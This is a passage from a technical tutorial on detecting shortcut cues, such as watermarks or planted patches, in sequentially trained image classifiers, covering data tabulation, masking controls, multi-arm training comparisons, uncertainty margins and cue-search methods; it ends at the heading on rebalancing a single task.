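The patch appeared only in the second task, so the experiment tests whether earlier training on unrelated pictures makes a network more or less likely to adopt a new cue. To test whether a network carries over reliance on a cue from the first task, an experiment would vary whether the cue predicts the label in that task and keep the second task the same.

The patch was also a weak shortcut because it marked both superclasses in the same way. A network could use it to narrow a picture down to those two superclasses, but not to choose between them. If the superclasses are equally common, a network that relied on the patch alone would get half of these pictures right. It could reach a threshold of 0.5 without learning anything about the objects, but not the chosen threshold of 0.6.

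With the patch covered, a network that relied heavily on it would tend to assign these pictures to the two superclasses that never had a patch, and its masking delta could approach +0.5. No network in the experiment came near this, including the scratch baseline, which shows that the patch had little effect even on a network with no earlier training. A cue that identifies each class separately has a much stronger effect. *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gave each CIFAR-10 class its own texture, and its networks, one of them a ResNet-18, then classified by texture on practically every picture where the texture conflicted with the object.

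Two more comparisons would have made the results easier to interpret. The first is a version of the second task without any patch. The baseline scored 0.628 on the patched superclasses and 0.706 on the others, and either the patch or a difference in difficulty between the superclasses could explain the gap. The second is a positive control, a network known to rely strongly on the shortcut cue. Gu and Shi describe the index as a practical screening tool, but it has not yet been tested on a known case of the problem, and its rates of missed cases and false alarms are unknown.

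Gu and Shi acknowledge that they tested only one network design, two tasks, and a synthetic, high-contrast cue in a fixed position. They recommend moving the patch at random, varying how conspicuous it is, and testing naturally occurring cues and larger networks. They also outline ways to approximate the mask when the cue is unknown.

### Related results from 2026

No one appears to have published a replication of the experiment or a study that applies the index to another dataset. The closest related result comes from sequences of symbols instead of photographs. In *Shortcut Solutions Learned by Transformers Impair Continual Compositional Reasoning*, Redman, Johnson and Robinson (2026) studied two kinds of transformer, the type of network behind current language models: BERT, which has separate weights in each layer, and ALBERT, which reuses the same weights in every layer.

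The networks had to work through short chains of operations, such as repeatedly flipping a triangle, where each step depends on the previous result. The steps appeared in shuffled order. Training covered chains of four steps, and the test included chains of up to six. Three tasks in a row had the same structure, but each used a different flip.

ALBERT and BERT both learned the four-step chains of the first task perfectly, but only ALBERT could continue to the fifth and sixth steps. BERT's accuracy on those steps was about 50%, the same as guessing. ALBERT learned the later tasks faster than the first. BERT benefited less from its earlier training, and one of its four runs never learned the later tasks. Redman and colleagues then examined which parts of the input smaller versions of the networks attended to. ALBERT mostly attended to the preceding step, as a step-by-step procedure would require,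 while BERT's later layers concentrated on a single symbol in the first step. The researchers interpret BERT's pattern as a shortcut.

In another experiment, the training sequence gradually combined the tasks and ended with the full problem. ALBERT reached an accuracy of around 85% on the fifth step, about the same as when it trained on the full problem from the start. BERT did worse than it did with direct training, and Redman and colleagues conclude that its early shortcut had become entrenched. This resembles the gap between cumulative and joint training on ConCon, where the final stage also contained the full problem and only the training history differed.

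The comparison with Gu and Shi's work is limited. BERT's shortcut is a way of computing the answer that fails on longer chains, so an experimenter cannot mask it like an incidental feature. Redman and colleagues inferred the shortcut from attention patterns, which show where a network draws information from but do not prove how it computes its answer. They also had no version of BERT that started without the shortcut. Their result supports the general idea that an early solution can limit later learning, but they did not test whether the index would detect this.

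Medical research also uses the psychological term Einstellung, but with a different meaning. *MedEinst*, by Chen, Huang and colleagues, tests language models on 5,383 pairs of clinical cases covering 49 diseases. Each pair has an ordinary case and a "trap" case, in which altered evidence changes the correct diagnosis. The Bias Trap Rate is the probability that a model misdiagnoses the trap case given that it diagnosed the ordinary one correctly. It measures how much a trained model relies on typical patterns. The test has no second task and no baseline trained from scratch, so a high rate would not show whether earlier training had made anything harder to learn.

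## Testing a task for a suspected cue

A practitioner who suspects a shortcut cue can start with the data, before training any network in sequence. Knowing how people gathered the data helps to identify likely cues, and a simple table shows which of them predict the label. Tests on trained networks come next, followed by repeated sequential training, which takes the most computation. In the running example, a network learns to tell cartons from suitcases, first in studio photographs and then in warehouse photographs, and the suspected cue is a watermark.

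### Step 1: List the candidate cues

A candidate cue is anything that might differ between classes because of how people collected the pictures, such as the camera, site, date or file format. *Key challenges for delivering clinical impact with artificial intelligence* gives several medical examples. One classifier was more likely to call a skin lesion malignant if the picture contained a ruler, because rulers appeared more often beside cancerous lesions. A hip-fracture detector used the scanner model and an "urgent" mark on some scans. A pneumonia detector learned to associate the disease with portable X-ray machines.

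A list of suspected cues that covers only patient attributes, such as age and sex, can miss the most serious ones. In *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI*, Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues (2025) audited 25,331 skin-lesion pictures. The year of collection and the original height and width of the image ranked above age, sex and skin colour as potential shortcuts. Image size can reveal which camera or clinic a picture came from, even though it has nothing to do with cancer.

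This step takes a few hours from someone who knows how the data were collected, and it needs no computing. If nobody recorded the cue, someone has to label it. At five seconds a picture, labelling 1,000 pictures for watermarks takes about an hour and a half.

### Step 2: Tabulate the cue against the label

The next step is to count how often each cue value occurs with each label, first within each task and then across the whole series. Suppose the studio task has 1,000 pictures, 500 from each class, and the watermark is aligned with the label in 95% of them.

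| | Watermark | No watermark |
|---|---|---|
| Cartons | 475 | 25 |
| Suitcases | 25 | 475 |

Mutual information measures how much the cue reveals about the label:

I = H(label) − H(label | cue)

H is uncertainty in bits. With two equally common classes, the label has 1 bit of uncertainty. Knowing whether a picture has the watermark reduces this to −0.95 log₂ 0.95 − 0.05 log₂ 0.05 ≈ 0.29 bits, so the watermark supplies about 0.71 bits of information about the label. In the table, only 50 of the 1,000 pictures conflict with the rule "watermark means carton".

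Repeating the count for the warehouse task shows whether the cue persists, vanishes or reverses. The figures below assume another 1,000 pictures, and "conflicting" always means conflicting with the studio rule.

| Watermark in the warehouse task | Conflicting pictures in that task | Bits in that task | Bits over both tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persists (95% aligned) | 50 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Vanishes as a cue (appears at random) | 500 | 0 | 0.15 |
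| Reverses (marks suitcases) | 950 | 0.71 | 0 |

As the last row shows, a table for the whole series would miss what Lesort calls a local spurious feature. If the second task has new classes, such as crates and barrels, its table should show which of them carries the watermark.

These counts take seconds, but there is no safe cut-off for the result. Drenkow and colleagues found that the year of collection scored only 0.052 in their audit, on a scale where 1 means that the cue determines the label. (In balanced two-class data, 0.05 bits corresponds to an alignment of roughly 63%.) To estimate the possible damage, they planted a visible artificial mark with a similar score, trained networks on the marked pictures, and then tested them with the mark reversed. In this worst case, the area under the curve (AUC) fell by about 0.2. The AUC is the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive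 case above a random negative one. Ranking the candidate cues by score is therefore better than discarding every cue with a low score.

### Step 3: Train a classifier on the cue alone

*Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) describes how to build a cue-only baseline. An experimenter reduces every training and test example to a chosen part of the input, then trains a new model from scratch and tests it. For a single recorded cue, this adds little information beyond the table, since the best rule using only the watermark will score about 95%. It is more useful for combinations of cues, and for backgrounds and borders that nobody has described in words.

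In *Mask of Truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025) used both kinds of baseline on chest X-rays. A simple classifier given only the patient's birth year and sex and the direction of the X-ray reached an AUC between 0.60 and 0.77 for five conditions. Networks trained on X-rays with a box covering the lungs did better and still reached 0.74 for pneumonia. A radiology resident shown X-rays with the lungs removed identified only 2 of the 35 conditions present. So the networks were probably using information that a doctor would not use, although some signs of disease can remain visible outside the lungs.

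It also helps to train a classifier to predict the cue from the picture, because a network can only use a cue it can detect. Drenkow and colleagues resized all their pictures to the same dimensions, but a network could still recover the original height with a score of 0.887 out of 1. Skin colour was moderately detectable (0.424) but had no measurable relation to the label, so it posed little risk as a shortcut.

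If the class affects how the picture looks, as a disease does, a separate cue predictor is trained on the pictures in each class. A single predictor trained on all the classes could identify the class and use it to predict the cue. Each predictor is tested on pictures held out from its training. With two classes and five held-out portions per class, each cue takes ten short training runs.

A high score on the cue-only baseline shows that the task can be solved without its core features, but the data may still contain shortcuts when the score is low. Suppose a watermark appears only on colour pictures of cartons and greyscale pictures of suitcases. A classifier given only the watermark, or only whether the picture is in colour, scores 50%, but one given both cues can get every answer right. Feng and colleagues found a milder case in a real dataset, where the task is to decide how one sentence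 relates to another. A model given only the second sentence scored 70.1%. Adding the last noun of the first sentence raised the score to 74.6%, equivalent to solving 15% of the examples that had seemed to require the full input.

The order of the data can also be a cue. Hammoud, Prabhu and colleagues (2023), in *Rapid Adaptation in Online Continual Learning*, studied streams of photographs in the order people had taken or uploaded them. Researchers usually measure adaptation in such streams by online accuracy, the accuracy on the next few pictures before the network trains on them. Hammoud and colleagues built a "blind" classifier that ignores the pictures and predicts the most common label among the last few. On a stream of landmark photographs with 10,788 classes, repeating the previous label was right 50% of the time, compared with 0.01% for a random baseline. On a stream where the task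 was to predict where each photograph was taken, the blind classifier scored 17%, compared with 2% for the random baseline.

Neural networks can exploit the same pattern. A network that trained only its last layer, and only on recent pictures, reached 82% online accuracy on the landmarks but 5% on earlier material. Hammoud and colleagues propose testing on pictures further ahead in the stream, at the smallest gap where the blind classifier does no better than chance. This gap was 256 pictures for the landmarks and 16,384 for the other stream. With this gap, accuracy on the landmarks fell by about 70 points for networks trained on recent pictures but hardly changed for networks trained on a uniform sample of the past.

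Anyone who measures how quickly a network adapts to an ordered stream should therefore run the blind classifier first. It takes very little effort, and no test that edits the pictures would reveal this cue.

### Step 4: Change only the cue in test pictures

The first three steps describe the data. To test whether a trained network uses the cue, an experimenter can change the cue in test pictures and count how many of the network's answers change, as Lee and colleagues did with their bias-flipped misclassification rate. Adding a watermark to an unmarked picture is often easier than removing one, because removal requires filling in the part of the picture that the watermark covered.

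Covering a suspected cue can itself cause errors. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out small squares in ImageNet pictures and tested a ResNet-50 on them. Its predictions changed rapidly even when the researchers covered the least relevant parts first. With half of each picture covered, the network assigned many pictures to a few unrelated classes, including maze, crossword puzzle and carton. Black masks might therefore make a network predict "carton" even if it does not use watermarks.

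Gu and Shi recommend controls that help separate the effect of the cue from that of the mask. Different fills, such as black, the average colour and a reconstructed background, should lead to the same conclusion, and masking images from classes without the cue should have little effect. A mask of the same size in a random position shows how much masking alone harms performance.

Suppose a network scores 90% on intact watermarked cartons, 70% with the watermark covered, and 84% with a mask of the same size in a random position. Covering the watermark lowers accuracy by 20 points, but 6 of those are probably due to masking in general, and the other 14 or so to the watermark itself.

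Jain and colleagues also tested two ways of reducing mask effects. The first was to cover random parts of the pictures during training. This made the ResNet's answers more stable, but it means testing a different network from the original. The second was to use a vision transformer, which processes a picture as a set of small squares and can leave some of them out. It kept most of its original answers even when large parts of the picture were missing.

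Edits to text need similar care. *MedQA-MM* (2026), an audit of medical questions with pictures, warns that a language model's edits can change a question's wording, plausibility or difficulty as well as the intended cue. When a cue is too difficult to edit, such as the gender of a face, the gap in accuracy between groups can be used instead, though it is a rougher measure.

This step requires no new training. Each test picture needs seven predictions, one for the intact picture and six for edited copies, in which one of three fills covers either the watermark or one random position. A set of 1,000 test pictures therefore needs 7,000 predictions. Checking by eye that the edits look right may take longer than the computation.

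### Step 5: Compare three training histories

The tests on edited pictures show that a network depends on a cue, but not whether that dependence came from an earlier task. Two published comparisons each answer part of this question. Gu and Shi compared sequentially trained networks with a baseline trained from scratch, and Lee and colleagues compared networks whose first task did or did not contain a predictive cue. The proposed design below combines the two comparisons and still needs to be tested on known cases.

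| Arm | First task | Second task |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scratch | None | Warehouse pictures |
| 2. Neutral history | Studio pictures, watermark unrelated to the label | The same warehouse pictures |
| 3. Cue history | Studio pictures, watermark 95% aligned with the label | The same warehouse pictures |

The difference between arms one and two shows the general effect of earlier training, whether helpful or harmful, and the difference between arms two and three isolates the effect of learning the cue.

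In arm two, assigning watermarks at random is better than removing them, because the network then becomes equally familiar with watermarks in both histories. The first tasks should also match in the number of pictures, the classes and the amount of training. All three arms need the same second-task data and test pictures. The experimenter should choose a suitable learning rate for each arm, because a poor rate could be mistaken for rigidity.

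Suppose arms one, two and three score 60%, 70% and 63% on warehouse pictures whose watermarks point to the wrong class. Comparing only arms one and three would suggest that earlier training raised accuracy by 3 points. Arm two, which has the neutral history, shows that earlier training could have raised it by 10, so learning the cue lowered accuracy by 7 points. Recording accuracy on pictures without watermarks throughout training also makes it possible to compare how quickly the networks learn.

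If the watermark remains a useful cue in the second task, the experiment tests whether the network's earlier reliance on it prevents the network from learning core features. If the watermark appears at random in the second task, the experiment tests whether the network keeps relying on it after it stops being useful. Running both versions doubles the number of second-task runs but requires no new first-task runs.

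One version of the experiment with five random seeds needs 15 second-task runs and ten first-task runs, since the scratch arm has no first task. Another continual learning method adds ten second-task runs if it can start from the same first-task networks. Methods that change how the network learns the first task, such as PackNet or generative replay, also need new first-task runs.

A natural cue makes arm two harder to build. In the 1,000 studio pictures, the two smallest groups have 25 pictures each, so a subset with equal groups would contain only 100 pictures. Arm three would then also have to use 100 pictures, at 95% alignment. The alternatives are to collect more pictures or to add and remove watermarks by editing.

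### Step 6: Decide, with the uncertainty stated

The number of conflicting test pictures often limits how much an experiment can show. For an accuracy p measured on n pictures, the approximate 95% margin is

1.96 √(p(1 − p) / n)

At 60% accuracy, 200 conflicting pictures give a margin of error of about ±7 percentage points. A test set of 1,000 pictures with 95% alignment has only 50 conflicting pictures, which gives about ±14 points. A margin of ±3 points would take about 1,000 conflicting pictures. If no pictures are edited, that requires a test set of 20,000.

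These margins apply to one network's accuracy. If two networks each had their own 200 test pictures, the margin for the difference in their accuracy would be about ±10 points. Testing both on the same pictures usually narrows the margin, because many pictures are easy or hard for both.

Accuracy also varies between training runs. If it has a standard deviation of 3 points between seeds in each arm, five seeds per arm give a margin of about ±4.4 points for the difference between arms. More seeds reduce this margin but do not make up for a small test set, because every network is tested on the same few pictures.

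The experimenter should decide in advance how large an effect would matter, for instance 5 points. If the whole confidence interval for the performance drop caused by the cue lies above 5 points, the task needs treatment. If the whole interval lies between −5 and +5, any effect is too small to matter. Any other result is inconclusive. Testing 20 harmless cues at the usual 5% level will produce one false alarm on average, so the experimenter should repeat a surprising result with new seeds and pictures.

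Failing to detect the suspected cue means little unless the procedure also detects a positive control, such as a planted cue that the network is known to use.

Even a precise negative result applies only to the cue, network and task order tested. It does not rule out reliance on an unlisted cue, or on a combination of cues that are harmless separately. A network trained on a longer series of tasks could also behave differently, since Lee and colleagues found that dependence on colour grew with the number of earlier tasks in which colour predicted the label.

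### Shortcut testing in medical imaging

In *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023) tested whether chest X-ray classifiers use age as a shortcut. Because age affects the risk of many diseases, they count its effect as a shortcut only if it makes error rates more unequal across ages without improving accuracy much.

Their method, ShorT, adds a second output that predicts age. Changing the strength and sign of its training signal makes the shared layers represent age more or less strongly. They trained 125 networks to detect effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs, using 25 settings with five seeds each. They then froze each network's shared layers and measured how well a simple predictor could recover age from them. If the networks use age as a shortcut, those that encode more age information should have a larger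 disparity in error rates.

The training data had three versions. In the original, patients with effusion were on average about three years older than those without it. The biased version widened this gap to 11.2 years, and the balanced version brought it close to zero. In the figures below, a positive rank correlation means that networks with more age information had larger disparities.

| Data | Rank correlation | p-value |
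|---|---|---|
| Original X-rays | 0.22 | 0.016 |
| Biased X-rays | 0.67 | below 0.001 |
| Balanced X-rays | −0.12 | 0.22 |
| Skin pictures (acne) | 0.18 | 0.075 |

The biased and balanced versions test the method on cases where the expected answer is known. Nobody has yet tested Gu and Shi's index this way. The two versions also show that recovering age from a network does not prove that the network uses it. Among networks from which age could be recovered about equally well, performance differed by an average of 1.6% per decade of age after balanced training and 47% after biased training.

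The acne result comes from a separate classifier of skin conditions. Acne patients were 18.6 years younger on average than the others, and the classifier's accuracy varied with age. Brown and colleagues found no systematic effect of age information, so they conclude that a shortcut was probably not the main cause. However, the correlation of 0.18 is close to the 0.22 they count as a shortcut in the original X-rays, so the evidence that the two cases differ is weak. ShorT also covers only one stage of training, so testing for rigidity would require adding a second task.

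Later tools make it easier to check many attributes, but most provide weaker evidence than an intervention. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) describes its evidence of reliance on a cue as correlational. In *ShortKit-ML*, Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues (2026) combined more than 20 detection methods in one package and compared 13 of them. Three of the 13 always reported a shortcut in artificial data that contained none. On one collection of chest X-rays, six to eight of the 13 methods flagged the patient's sex, depending on the network. When the three unreliable methods were excluded, three to five of the remaining ten flagged it.

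A test that hides the relevant part of a picture can also miss a cue inside that part. Sourget and colleagues trained networks to detect glaucoma from pictures of the back of the eye, where doctors examine the optic disc. The AUC was 0.78 with only the disc visible and 0.58 with the disc hidden, which suggests the networks relied on the right region. But when Sourget and colleagues slightly enlarged the visible area around the disc in the pictures of one class only, the AUC of the disc-only networks rose to 1.0. The networks were therefore sensitive to the apparent size of the disc, which is not a sign of glaucoma on its own.

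## Searching for cues nobody has named

Editing test pictures and comparing training histories work only if somebody already suspects the right cue. Other methods search for candidates, but a person must still decide whether each result is a shortcut cue or a core feature.

| Method | Input | Output | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion and deletion masks | A trained network and test pictures | Regions whose removal changes the answers | The regions belong to the object itself |
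| Background or colour replacement | A trained network and edited pictures | The drop in accuracy after the edit | Cues on the object remain |
| Clustering | Explanation maps or internal features | Groups of similar pictures | The groups have no names |
| Prediction depth | Responses of every layer | Pictures that the first layers can classify | Easy core features give the same result |
| Loss splitting | Each example's loss after a few epochs | A list of high-loss examples | Wrong labels and hard pictures are also on the list |
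| Concept descriptions | A trained network and a language or vision-language model | Candidate cues in words | The describing model does not recognise the cue |

### Masks without a named cue

Gu and Shi propose three substitutes for masking a known cue, but did not test them. In one, occlusion sensitivity, the experimenter slides a small square across a picture and records how much each position affects the network's answer, then covers the most influential 2–5% of pixels and calculates the masking delta. In a 32 × 32 CIFAR picture, that is 20 to 51 pixels, enough to cover the 16-pixel magenta patch.

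Attribution-guided deletion first scores each pixel's influence, often using gradients. The experimenter averages the scores over many pictures of a class and deletes the same high-scoring area from every test picture. This works for a watermark that always appears in one corner, but if the watermark moves around, averaging would dilute its scores.

The third option replaces whole backgrounds or colour channels with content unrelated to the class. It can remove many possible cues at once, so a drop in accuracy does not show which one the network relied on.

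A more basic problem is that masks chosen by influence cover whatever the network uses most, so masking should also lower accuracy for a network that recognises cartons by their flaps. This way of choosing pixels is therefore more likely to exaggerate reliance on a cue than to understate it, although Gu and Shi treat the result as a conservative indicator. Subtracting the scratch baseline's masking delta may not correct the error, so somebody has to look at what the masks cover. If each network has its own mask, the two deltas describe different parts of the picture, and a shared mask will suit one network better than the other.

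### Explanation maps and unknown cues

An explanation map colours each pixel by its estimated influence on the network's answer. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether such maps reveal a cue the viewer does not know about. They used hand X-rays, knee X-rays and dog photographs, and planted a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background in one class. To confirm that a network relied on the cue, they added it to pictures of other classes and counted how often the answer switched to the cue's class. They classed a network as cue-reliant if this rate was above 85% and as sound if it was below 10%.

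They then compared maps using a similarity score, on which 0.2–0.4 is weak, 0.5–0.7 moderate and above 0.75 high. Four ways of making maps gave these results for the tag on hand X-rays:

- **Cue-reliant networks, tag visible:** the maps had a similarity of 0.65 to 0.81 to an ideal map that highlights only the tag.
- **Sound networks, tag visible:** the similarity to the same ideal map was still 0.46 to 0.61, although these networks did not use the tag.
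- **Both kinds of network, no tag in the picture:** the similarity between their maps was 0.35 to 0.39 for three methods and 0.75 for the fourth.

The maps could therefore support an existing suspicion about a visible tag, but they also tended to highlight a tag that the network ignored. None of the four methods reliably revealed reliance on the blur. The low similarity in the third comparison shows that the maps differed, but a viewer with only one network has no second set of maps for comparison.

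Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, to rate from 1 to 5 whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier. Participants who knew nothing about possible cues gave the cue-reliant network a median rating of 4 without explanations and 3 with any of three kinds of explanation. The explanations reduced their confidence but did not lead them to reject the network. Among participants who had been warned about cues, only those using concept activation rejected it, giving it a median rating of 2. Concept activation measures how much an answer depends on a concept the user supplies, so the user must first name a candidate cue.

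Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that explanations contain information that people often cannot see. For each planted cue, they trained 100 networks that relied on it and 100 that did not. They then trained a classifier to distinguish the two kinds using explanations from 70 networks of each, and tested it on explanations from the remaining 60. With heatmaps, the classifier was right 72–83% of the time on simple drawings of shapes and 99–100% on computer-generated 3D shapes. On the 3D shapes, it was at least 98% accurate even for pictures that contained no cue and came from classes that had never had one.

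This shows that reliance on a cue can leave traces throughout a network's explanations, but it does not provide a way to find an unknown cue, because the classifier learned from 140 networks whose reliance on that same cue was already known.

### Clustering explanations and features

Comparing maps across a whole class can reveal patterns that a single map does not. Early methods, which *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) dates to 2019, grouped similar maps automatically, and people then inspected the groups. For cartons, one group might contain maps centred on the flaps and another might contain maps centred on the corner with the watermark. Clustering is unlikely to reveal a cue that the maps do not show, such as the background blur.

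Researchers can also cluster a network's internal features. *Towards Unbiased Continual Learning* runs each new task's pictures through a frozen, pre-trained network and uses k-means to divide each class into eight clusters. K-means assigns each picture to the nearest cluster centre, moves each centre to the average of its pictures, and repeats these steps until the clusters stop changing.

The result is a set of numbered groups. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) object in *UNMASK* that a group's number does not explain what its members have in common. The shared trait may also be irrelevant to the class label. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, Fazla and Hashemi (2026) show pairs of bird photographs that two networks represented as similar mainly because of their backgrounds, even when the birds looked very different. Clusters based on these features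 could separate land from water whether or not the background predicted the species. The next step is therefore to count how often the trait occurs in each class.

### Prediction depth

Murali, Puli and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Distribution Shift*, look for cues in the first layers of a network. They argue that a cue is harmful only if it is easier to learn than the core feature, and that the first layers learn easy features early in training. Their measure, prediction depth, is the number of layers a network needs to settle on an answer for a picture. The calculation has three steps:

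1. Record each layer's responses to a sample of labelled training pictures.
2. At each layer, find the sample pictures with the most similar responses to the new picture, and take a majority vote of their labels.
3. Find the first layer from which the vote stays the same until the end.

If four layers predict "suitcase", "carton", "carton" and "carton", the depth is 2. Murali and colleagues plot the depths of many pictures and treat a large peak in the first layers as a warning.

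One test added a white patch to images of handwritten Japanese characters, in a different position for each of the ten classes. The mean depth was 1.06 with the patches and 5.25 without them. The network trained with patches scored about 8% on the original characters, compared with about 98% for one trained without them.

They found a natural cue in chest X-rays used to detect a collapsed lung, the visible chest drain that doctors use to treat it. After one epoch, the depths already had peaks at layers 4 and 40, and heatmaps for the early layers highlighted drains and other irrelevant objects. The AUC was 0.94 when the patients with a collapsed lung had drains and 0.74 when they did not, with the same healthy patients in both comparisons. Given Adebayo and colleagues' results, this difference is stronger evidence than the heatmaps that the network relied on drains.

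A low depth shows that a picture is easy for the network, but not why. The peaks in the X-ray experiment were suspicious because radiologists find the condition difficult to recognise, but there is no similar reason to expect cartons and suitcases to be hard to tell apart.

One shortcut can also hide another early in training. In the Waterbirds experiment in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, a network without pre-training at first classified every picture as a land bird, the most common class.

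### Splitting examples by loss

Loss splitting uses the mistakes that a network makes early in training. Fazla and Hashemi prove, for an idealised very wide network and two classes, that the cue dominates at first if

s(2a − 1) > c

where s is the strength of the cue, c the strength of the core feature and a the share of cue-aligned examples. If 95% of the examples are aligned, the cue needs to be only about 1.11 times as strong as the core feature. For some initial period, the expected loss is then below ln 2 ≈ 0.69 for every cue-aligned example and above it for every cue-conflicting one. A loss of ln 2 corresponds to giving each class a probability of 50%. The theorem does not say how long this period lasts.

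To see what else ends up above the line, suppose the two-weight model with stamps takes one training step on 1,000 pictures, with a learning rate of 0.4. The cue weight rises from zero to 0.50 and the core weight to 0.18.

| Pictures | Number | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (stamp and shape both fit the label) | 900 | 1.67 | 0.17 |
| Cue-conflicting (only the shape fits) | 50 | −1.31 | 1.55 |
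| Mislabelled (neither fits) | 20 | −1.67 | 1.85 |
| Hard (glare hides the stamp and the shape is misleading) | 30 | −0.18 | 0.79 |

A cut-off of 0.69 produces a list of 100 pictures, but only 50 of them are correctly labelled pictures with the wrong stamp. The mislabelled pictures have the highest losses, so somebody who checked only the top 20 would find none of those 50. The stamp contradicts the recorded label in 70 of the 100 listed pictures and in none of the other 900, but a person still has to notice the stamps.

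A hard picture can also go undetected. A boxy suitcase that looks like a carton but has a clear red stamp would have a loss of only 0.24. Fazla and Hashemi therefore argue that a single loss score mainly measures the cue, and they train two networks to score the cue and the core feature separately.

The first network specialises in the cue. After each epoch, each example gets a new weight of exp(−loss / median loss), which favours examples the network already fits well. Training then freezes this network and adds the logarithms of its probabilities to the second network's scores, which pushes the second network to learn what the first one missed. In principle, a picture that conflicts with the cue should be hard for the first network but not the second, while a mislabelled one should be hard for both.

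The best time to measure the loss depends on the data. *Towards Unbiased Continual Learning* waits five epochs for the loss gap between aligned and conflicting examples to grow, then uses the losses to fill a replay buffer. SPARE, which *Bias in the Shadows* (2026) describes briefly, applies clustering early in training instead.

Loss splitting cannot find cue-conflicting examples if every example is cue-aligned. Methods that depend on errors have a similar weakness. *BiasEdit* (2026) reports that the performance of one such method, B2T, varied widely with the share of cue-conflicting examples, although this result comes from the developers of a competing method.

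### Detection rates of newer methods

Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts*, tested a method that describes possible cues in words. They paired each of five target sounds with a background sound, such as applause with laughter. In the biased training data, every clip of the target sound also contained its partner. Four of the five classifiers did significantly worse when the partner was absent. For example, recall for liquid sounds fell from 0.85 to 0.58 without female speech.

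The method masks short segments of each clip to find those that most influence the classifier, and keeps roughly the top tenth. Six audio-language models describe these segments. A language model then condenses each model's descriptions of 30 clips into five concepts per class, and the method keeps concepts shared by at least three of the six models.

This clearly identified three of the four learned cues. For the fourth, wind behind birdsong, it produced only "continuous sound". It did not list a clock for the classifier that had not learned to rely on one, or any of the planted cues for the five classifiers trained on clean data. However, the lists for the clean classifiers did include distractions, such as "beep" and "explosion" for applause, which an auditor would have had to investigate.

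UNMASK, Ravuru and Srivastava's method for text, works in four steps:

1. A language model reads examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns, each written as a short program that can check any text.
2. Statistical tests keep the patterns that predict a label in one part of the data and again in another.
3. The method checks whether the classifier predicts that label too often when the pattern is present but the label is wrong.
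4. A language model edits the pattern out while keeping the meaning, and a second model checks the edit. The pattern counts as a cue if the probability of its associated label falls significantly.

On MultiNLI, this confirmed nine of ten patterns for a BERT classifier and six for RoBERTa, a related model. Both classifiers learned from the same data, so counting patterns in the data could not have shown this difference. Nobody knows how many cues MultiNLI contains, so these counts don't give a detection rate.

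*Gradient-based Model Shortcut Detection for Time Series Classification* (2025) reports that its method identified 79% of the datasets with a shortcut and raised no false alarms on ordinary datasets.

Two recent methods for images also search for concepts. *CUBIC* (2025) does so without a list of candidates or examples of the classifier's failures. *ConceptScope* (2025) builds a dictionary of visual concepts and identifies those that may bias a classifier. It builds the dictionary with a sparse autoencoder, a network that separates internal responses into individual features. The dictionary is limited to concepts that CLIP, the underlying vision-language model, represents, and its concepts were less accurate for facial emotions and textures than for more general pictures.

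### Planting a cue to test the search

A planted cue can also serve as a positive control for a search. It should be tested at several strengths, because a method that finds a perfect cue may miss a weaker one. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes an experiment that added a coloured square to the corner of some dog pictures. As the share of dogs with the square increased over four levels, the network became less accurate on dogs without it and on ships with it. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* describes a similar check that weakens the cue instead. The method's main score fell as more examples contradicted the link between the cue and the label.

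For the studio pictures, an experimenter might plant a small symbol that agrees with the label in 60%, 80%, 95% or 100% of cases, and train 20 networks at each level and 20 without the symbol. Adding the symbol to test pictures shows which networks learned to use it. Someone who does not know about the symbol then runs the search on all 100 networks. The results should give the detection rate at each level among the networks that learned the cue, and the false-alarm rate among those trained without it. A second planted cue, such as a slight blur, would test whether the method works only on small, visible objects.

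Small tests leave a lot of uncertainty. Bolaños and colleagues found three of four cues, which gives a 95% interval of 19% to 99% for the detection rate. Finding 15 of 20 would narrow it to 51% to 91%. Even with no false alarms in ten clean networks, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 31%. Natural cues may also be harder to find than planted ones, so a method that finds a planted symbol might still miss a natural cue.

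### What a sequence of tasks adds

Most of these methods need the training pictures, which may be gone by the time anyone suspects a problem. A random buffer of 100 pictures from the studio task would contain only about five cue-conflicting ones, and dividing each of its two classes into eight clusters would leave about six pictures per cluster. It is therefore better to search during each task and keep the results, such as early losses and cluster numbers, after deleting the pictures.

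The starting weights also affect the results. If the stamps from the first task persist in the second, the inherited two-weight network begins with a loss of 0.03 on aligned pictures and 3.63 on conflicting ones, so loss splitting works even before training on the second task. But useful features from earlier tasks can also produce low losses and low prediction depths. Running the same search on the scratch baseline would help identify these cases.

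A search can correctly find no cues in one task and still miss a feature that becomes a cue in the next. Watermarks that appear at random on cartons and suitcases do not predict the label, but they might later appear only on crates. A feature can also become harmful because the new core feature is harder to learn. In Murali and colleagues' ranking, pictures of clothing have a mean depth of 3.9, compared with 2.2 for digits and 5.0 for Japanese characters. By their argument, clothing would be a harmful cue when the core feature is the characters, but not when it is the digits.

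As a precaution, practitioners can store scores for concepts such as watermarks, backgrounds and colours for every picture, even when none of them predicts the current label. These scores take up much less space than the pictures, and practitioners can compare them with the labels again whenever a new task arrives. This would not reveal a feature that the list of concepts left out.

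## Rebalancing the data and the replay buffer

Once practitioners have found a shortcut cue, they can change which examples the network trains on so that the cue no longer predicts the label and the network has to use the core feature to lower its loss. In sequential training, they can do this both for each new task's data and for the old examples in the replay buffer.

### Balancing a single task

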